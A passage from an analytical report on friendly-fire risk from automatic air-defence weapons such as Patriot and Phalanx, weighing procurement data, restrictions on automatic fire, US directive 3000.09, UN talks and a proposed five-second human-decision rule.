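| PAC-3 MSE interceptors for Patriot and the Navy | $1.6 billion | 3,203, for $14.0 billion | None directly; batteries can fire more often |
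| New radars for Patriot | Number not given | 12 | Possibly larger, because they see in all directions |
| Indirect Fire Protection Capability, a ground-based defence against drones and cruise missiles | $0.96 billion | $1.8 billion | Larger if the money buys more launchers |

Having more interceptors does not by itself put friendly aircraft within range of a battery more often. A friendly jet that flies past a Patriot battery is in much the same danger whether the Army has two reloads for the battery or ten. Larger stocks could still raise the risk indirectly, because crews with plenty of missiles have less reason to hold fire when in doubt. A faulty battery could also keep firing for longer.

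The new radars could matter more, even though they replace old ones. Patriot's present radar covers one sector, while its successor has three arrays that cover the full circle. A battery could then track friendly aircraft that used to pass behind it, so exposures could rise even if the Army added no batteries. The wider coverage might also help the crew recognise an aircraft, because they could follow it for longer. According to the document, the Army has approval for 17 Patriot battalions, but it doesn't specify how many of these would be new.

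The request may also overstate what the military will soon receive. In *The Pentagon wants a 188 percent bump for missile procurement* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the request probably covers several years of production, because factories could not expand that fast in one year. All but 27 of the 857 THAAD interceptors depend on a separate spending bill, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some members of Congress have expressed concern about relying on such money.

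Counter-drone purchases are even harder to count. On 29 September 2026 officials announced contracts worth up to $4.15 billion in total with ten companies, as part of a plan to reach $7 billion within about a month. But they had committed only $50 million to the ten companies, and did not say which products they would buy or when they would receive them, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards*. The contracts cover sensors and command systems as well as weapons. One of the companies is SmartShooter, whose Smash rifle sight cannot fire without a soldier.

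Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition, told reporters he did not want to be "locked into a single vendor". Buying from many companies reduces the danger that one software fault will affect every weapon. But it also creates more combinations of radars, weapons and control systems that must exchange tracks correctly. Ingraham said the military's online marketplace could turn orders into deliveries in less than a month. That would leave little time to test each combination or train its crew.

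None of these sources gives the number of weapons that can fire without an order or how long crews leave them in automatic mode. They show that the United States intends to field much more air defence, but opportunities for accidents could grow much more or much less than spending does.

### The data that would settle the question

To estimate the effect of adding systems, a researcher would need five kinds of record from each weapon:

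- the hours it spent in each firing mode;
- the friendly and civilian objects that came within its reach in those hours, and any false tracks;
- every wrong firing decision or recommendation, including those that led to no shot;
- who stopped each one, how, and with how much time left;
- the software version, the state of the IFF system, and the other radars and weapons nearby.

The researcher could then compare a battery's errors before and after another system arrived nearby, with similar traffic in both periods. The 12 new Patriot radars will presumably reach units at different times, so the researcher could use batteries still waiting for one to estimate what would have happened without the change.

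Wrong classifications would be much more informative than shootdowns because there are more of them. If a system mislabelled one flight in 1,000, 41,000 flights would produce about 41 errors, with a 95% range of roughly 29 to 56. The top of that range is about twice the bottom, compared with 30 times for the range based on the two shootdowns. A military could detect a doubling of the error rate without waiting for fatal accidents. It would still need the records of interventions, because classification errors alone would not show how often crews stop them from leading to a shot in combat.

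Some of this information was never recorded. The data recorders in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 were not working, and Hawley had only anecdotes about the near misses of 1991. Other information is secret, including the Defense Science Board's full report. Militaries have good reasons to conceal when their weapons are in automatic mode and what those weapons mistake for a missile, because an enemy could exploit both.

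Investigators also tend to collect the wrong details for this purpose. *Machine Failing* argues that military boards of inquiry usually avoid examining the design process, partly because their members do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. The 153-page report on Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Such an inquiry can explain what a crew did, but it gives little help in judging whether other ships with the same equipment are at risk.

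Sources differ even on basic counts. *Machine Failing* puts Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 at three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, while Scharre uses two in 11, or 18%. The higher figure includes an incident in which an F-16 fired on a Patriot radar, although Patriot launched nothing. With so few events, counting that incident raises the rate by more than a third.

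## Restrictions on automatic fire and their cost

Militaries can make automatic mode safer by limiting what the weapon may fire at, where and when. Most limits also make a real missile more likely to get through, but some reduce protection far less than others.

### Six restrictions

| Restriction | Error it prevents | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode for one class of target, such as ballistic missiles | Automatic shots at objects the system has correctly classified as aircraft | Automatic fire at enemy aircraft that appear suddenly |
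| No-fire sector | Any shot towards a place where friends are, however the system has labelled them | Cover against missiles from that direction |
| Return corridor, a set route and height for friendly aircraft | Mistaking an aircraft for a threat because of how it is flying | Some readiness against an enemy who uses the corridor |
| Raising and lowering the mode with the threat | Wrong automatic shots in quiet periods | Cover against a surprise attack |
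| Second approval | A mistake by one operator | Several seconds per shot |
| IFF check before the crew enables automatic mode | Treating a friendly aircraft's silence as a sign of an enemy when the equipment is broken | Automatic fire until the crew fixes the fault |

Limiting automatic mode to one class of target works only if the system classifies objects correctly. The battery that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the limit failed because the system had labelled the aircraft a missile. In a hypothetical example, a system observes 100,000 friendly flights and labels 10 of them as missiles. It correctly labels the rest as aircraft, but 20 of those have broken transponders and so meet its criteria for enemy aircraft. Limiting automatic mode to missiles prevents 20 wrong engagements and leaves 10. The limit usually weakens the defence only slightly,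 because with most aircraft the crew has minutes to decide whether to fire.

No-fire sectors don't depend on classification. The battleship USS Missouri was about 270 metres long and at least two miles from USS Jarrett when Jarrett's Phalanx hit it, so it took up at most about five degrees of the circle around the gun. Blocking ten degrees would probably have protected Missouri and left 97% of the circle open, provided the blocked sector was adjusted as the ships moved. Another ship's gun would need to cover the gap. Sectors are less effective for interceptors, which can turn after launch and lock on to something else.

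Keeping friendly forces and automatic weapons apart can work very well. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes CAPTOR, an American Cold War mine that released a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, considers its risk of a wrong engagement extremely low. The mine ignored surface ships, it operated in deep water where there were no civilian objects, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and could avoid them. Aircraft, however, can't avoid the ship or base where they have to land, so they need a corridor.

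The evidence for corridors comes mostly from cases where they were missing or badly planned. Nobody had set one up for the F/A-18. The Tornado kept to its published speeds and heights, but the planners had not considered where the Patriot batteries were. A corridor also helps only if the weapon's crew takes it into account, and the crew of USS Vincennes fired at an airliner climbing along a recognised corridor.

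Crews can switch into and out of automatic mode successfully if they have enough warning. USS Missouri's crew switched its four guns to automatic as an Iraqi missile approached in 1991, but USS Stark's gun was still in standby when two missiles hit the ship. Limiting the time spent in automatic mode may protect friendly aircraft less than it appears to, because they often fly while the enemy is attacking. Using the mode for only two hours a day removes 92% of friendly aircraft's exposures to automatic fire if their flights are spread evenly through the day, but only 50% if half the flights take place in those two hours.

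A second approval prevents few errors if both people rely on the same information. Suppose one operator approves 60% of wrong shots. A second, equally fallible operator who judges independently would reduce that to 36%. But if the second sees the same screen and agrees with 90% of the first operator's mistakes, 54% of wrong shots still go ahead. The Patriot command post and two batteries reinforced one another's error in this way before the F/A-18 shootdown. Two five-second checks would also take longer than the roughly nine seconds that an early Phalanx allows against a missile flying slightly slower than sound.

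IFF checks have the fewest drawbacks, but a single check is not enough. The Tornado's transponder passed a test on the ground and then probably lost power. If each of 12 jets has a 2% chance of a broken transponder, there is a 22% chance that at least one transponder is broken. A ship can find most of these faults by querying each jet as it leaves and again as it returns. The crew also has to test its own equipment and tell the next watch about any fault, which did not happen on USS Gettysburg. The Phalanx gun apparently doesn't use IFF, so these checks would protect aircraft from the ship's missiles but not directly from the gun.

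### A ship expecting its own jets back

Automatic fire is hardest to restrict when friendly aircraft return during a missile attack. In an invented example, a cruiser has long-range interceptors and a Phalanx gun. Four jets are returning to a nearby carrier from the west at 250 metres a second, while an enemy to the east fires missiles that fly just above the sea. The jets' corridor stays above 3,000 metres and at least 10 kilometres from the cruiser.

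The captain could use four rules:

1. The gun stays in automatic mode, because jets in the corridor are far outside its range.
2. Interceptors launch automatically only at fast objects below 100 metres coming from the east. An operator must approve any other launch.
3. Each jet answers an IFF query on its way out and again when it enters the corridor. If one is silent, the crew tells every ship to expect a friendly jet without a working transponder.
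4. These rules remain in force until the number of jets that have landed, or are otherwise accounted for, matches the number that took off.

The second rule barely weakens the ship's defence if the radar detects a missile early. Suppose a missile approaches from the west at 300 metres a second and the radar detects it 28 kilometres away. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres a second can meet it five kilometres from the ship if the crew launches within about 72 seconds of detection. If the missile flies at 700 metres a second and the radar detects it only 10 kilometres away, the crew has about two seconds to launch.

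| Event | Everything automatic | Everything semi-automatic until the jets land | The four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low missile from the east | Interceptors and gun can fire at once | Both wait for approval | Interceptors and gun can fire at once |
| Slow missile from the west, detected early | Interceptors and gun can fire at once | Over a minute to approve an interceptor | Over a minute to approve an interceptor; gun is ready |
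| Fast missile from the west, detected late | Interceptors and gun can fire at once | Probably no shot in time | Probably no interceptor in time; gun is ready |
| Jet in the corridor, labelled a missile | Interceptor launches unless someone stops it | Launches only if someone approves | Launches only if someone approves |
| Damaged jet flying straight at the cruiser | Interceptors or gun may fire | Neither fires without approval | Gun may fire |

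The four rules weaken the defence against a fast missile from an unexpected direction. They also leave a damaged jet in some danger if it has to leave the corridor. The jet would take 33 seconds to fly from 10 kilometres away to the gun's firing range. In that time, the ship's crew could tell the pilot to turn away or block the gun from firing in his direction. Putting the whole gun in standby would also protect him, but it would leave the ship without its last layer of defence.

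Real systems allow some of this flexibility. Aegis crews can enter conditions for automatic fire in advance, and Work notes that both Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. But the fourth rule may matter more than the firing mode. Gettysburg's captain ordered the shots himself, and his crew thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. A correct count of the jets still flying would have given him a reason to doubt that the approaching objects were missiles.

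### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense leaves most of these choices to commanders. Its 2023 directive exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". "Materiel" means equipment, not people. The exemption applies even if the weapon is away from the base or ship it protects and linked to it by a network.

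Exempt weapons miss a useful check. In a senior review before development, three officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", which would include friendly aircraft and civilians. The exemption does not remove the directive's other requirements:

- The services must test the weapon realistically, and test it again after changes.
- The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. Otherwise it must stop or get further input from an operator.
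- The controls must show clearly what the system will do and what the operator has to do.
- Officials should record why the weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.
- Commanders may not use the weapon outside the exempted purposes without specific approval.

The requirement for clear controls addresses a problem from 2003, when an order to ready Patriot launchers was in effect an order to fire. But the directive sets no minimum time for a human decision, no fixed limit on how long automatic mode may stay on, and no specific rule for when friendly aircraft are nearby. When the Pentagon released this version, the official in charge of the policy said it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

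This text may no longer be current, because the update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The White House memorandum behind it requires yearly reviews of the directive and requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems, but calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It does not mention defensive weapons.

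US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an accident so that a host country would restrict American forces' access to its bases or airspace. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a broader directive that would also cover software that chooses targets and commands other weapons. In air defence, the directive's testing rules could then apply to the network connecting radars and launchers as well as to each launcher.

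A U.S. Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). U.S. Congress' legislative text *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* sets notification requirements for waivers of the directive. Such notices would provide little information about Phalanx or Patriot, because weapons exempt from senior review don't need a waiver of it.

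Written rules are also weak evidence of what happens in practice. A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The department is meanwhile trying to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster approval could leave less time to test how a new weapon behaves near friendly aircraft.

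### The UN talks and the Red Cross

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts especially harmful arms. Work reports that the lack of an agreed definition slowed the talks, although the members agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. A group of government experts then had until a review conference in November 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus.

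The group's drafts from 2024 and 2025 would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war and would regulate the others. They describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. Phalanx in automatic mode fits that description, although a government could argue that a gun for shooting down missiles isn't "lethal" in the intended sense. The drafts would probably regulate most defensive weapons rather than ban them, because crews can use them lawfully against missiles.

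The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, published its position in 2021. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and on any that target people. For all others, it recommends four kinds of limit:

- on targets, for example by allowing only objects that are military by nature;
- on how long, over how large an area and on what scale the weapon operates;
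- on the situation, for example by allowing use only where there are no civilians;
- on human control, so that a supervisor can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

A gun on a ship far out at sea can meet all four restrictions fairly easily. An incoming missile is military by nature, the gun's range is short, and there are usually few civilians nearby. Defences around a town are harder to reconcile with the ICRC's position. If governments applied its example about civilians strictly, they could not use C-RAM in automatic mode beside a city, even to stop shells from falling on the people there. The requirement for timely intervention is also hard to meet with a gun that fires 50 or more rounds a second.

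### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds of human decision time before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The proposal excludes "time-critical defensive systems" but does not list which weapons qualify.

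ARI bases the five-second figure on research into how quickly people can understand a situation. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian study of tools for distinguishing friend from foe. ARI concludes that people need roughly three seconds for even minimal awareness and gain little after about seven. Five seconds would give a supervisor one second for each of the five steps needed to stop a wrong engagement.

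Five seconds also seems too short by ARI's own reasoning. ARI writes that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless, because the operator can't assess a recommendation and override it in time. If so, operators under a five-second rule would often approve recommendations without really checking them. ARI accepts that crews need training and suitable displays as well as time. Its stronger argument is that the rule would make human approval the default, so a military would have to justify each exception.

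The case for excluding last-ditch defences is that a five-second pause would make them too slow. An early Phalanx took three seconds to react, so with the pause it could first fire eight seconds after detection. A missile flying at 700 metres a second would have hit the ship 7.8 seconds after detection. On a tank, the pause would make active protection useless, because a rocket flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, which is farther than soldiers usually fire such rockets.

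In a mass attack, an operator may have too little time to approve fire at each missile. If 20 missiles arrive together and the operator has five seconds to approve fire at all of them, that leaves a quarter of a second for each. If the operator takes five seconds for each, the last approval comes after 100 seconds.

The main objection to the exclusion is that it exempts the weapons with the longest accident record. Much of ARI's evidence about failed supervision comes from Patriot in 2003, but the rule would not apply to Patriot if it counts as a time-critical defence. ARI replies in part that modern machine-learning systems are more dangerous than older weapons, whose fixed rules let engineers trace an error afterwards. But tracing an error after an accident does not prevent that accident, and investigators could not accurately replay the F/A-18 engagement.

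A long record does not necessarily mean a high accident rate, though, since Patriot and Phalanx have been in service for over 40 years and few of their known accidents were clearly automatic. A five-second pause also probably would not have prevented the Patriot shootdowns. In the Tornado case, the crew probably had about a minute, not the ten seconds or less that ARI assumes. In the F/A-18 case, a pause might have given someone time to check the object's speed on the console, but the staff were already confident that it was a missile.

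Congress could narrow the exclusion by applying it to individual engagements instead of whole weapons. The software already estimates when an object will arrive, so it could require the pause whenever there was time for one. An early Phalanx would wait five seconds before firing at the slower missile, which takes 12 seconds to come within firing range, but would fire at the faster one without the pause. Patriot would have to wait before firing at most aircraft. The rule would still fail if the system mistook a distant jet for a missile about to hit, because the same error would cancel the pause.

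### Leaving a unit undefended

Militaries can reply that a restriction meant to prevent wrong shots may leave a unit undefended, and there is good evidence for this. USS Stark's gun was in standby during the attack that killed 37 sailors, and in 2003 the Air Force in effect took Patriot out of the war by requiring Air Force permission for every shot. An enemy who knows about a fixed delay or a blocked sector can also plan an attack around it.

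The objection is strongest against measures that delay a correct shot, such as standby, a second approval or a fixed decision time. Even then, the harm from the delay depends on the threat. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres a second covers only 250 metres during a five-second pause, so a crew that detects it several kilometres away loses little by checking, but a crew that detects a fast missile late may lose the ship if it pauses to check.

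Other measures largely avoid the objection because they improve identification before an attack begins. Testing IFF, planning corridors around the batteries, keeping an accurate count of aircraft in flight and telling the next watch about faults do not delay any shot. They take staff time, and a force may have to repair equipment or change its flight plans. But if an IFF test fails during an attack, the commander still has to choose between automatic fire and the safety of his own pilots.

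No-fire sectors weaken a defense unless another weapon covers the gap, and narrower target criteria weaken it unless intelligence about the enemy is good. If the Army had limited Patriot's criteria to the known Iraqi threat, as the British inquiry wanted, a battery could have had no defense against an Iraqi missile that nobody expected.
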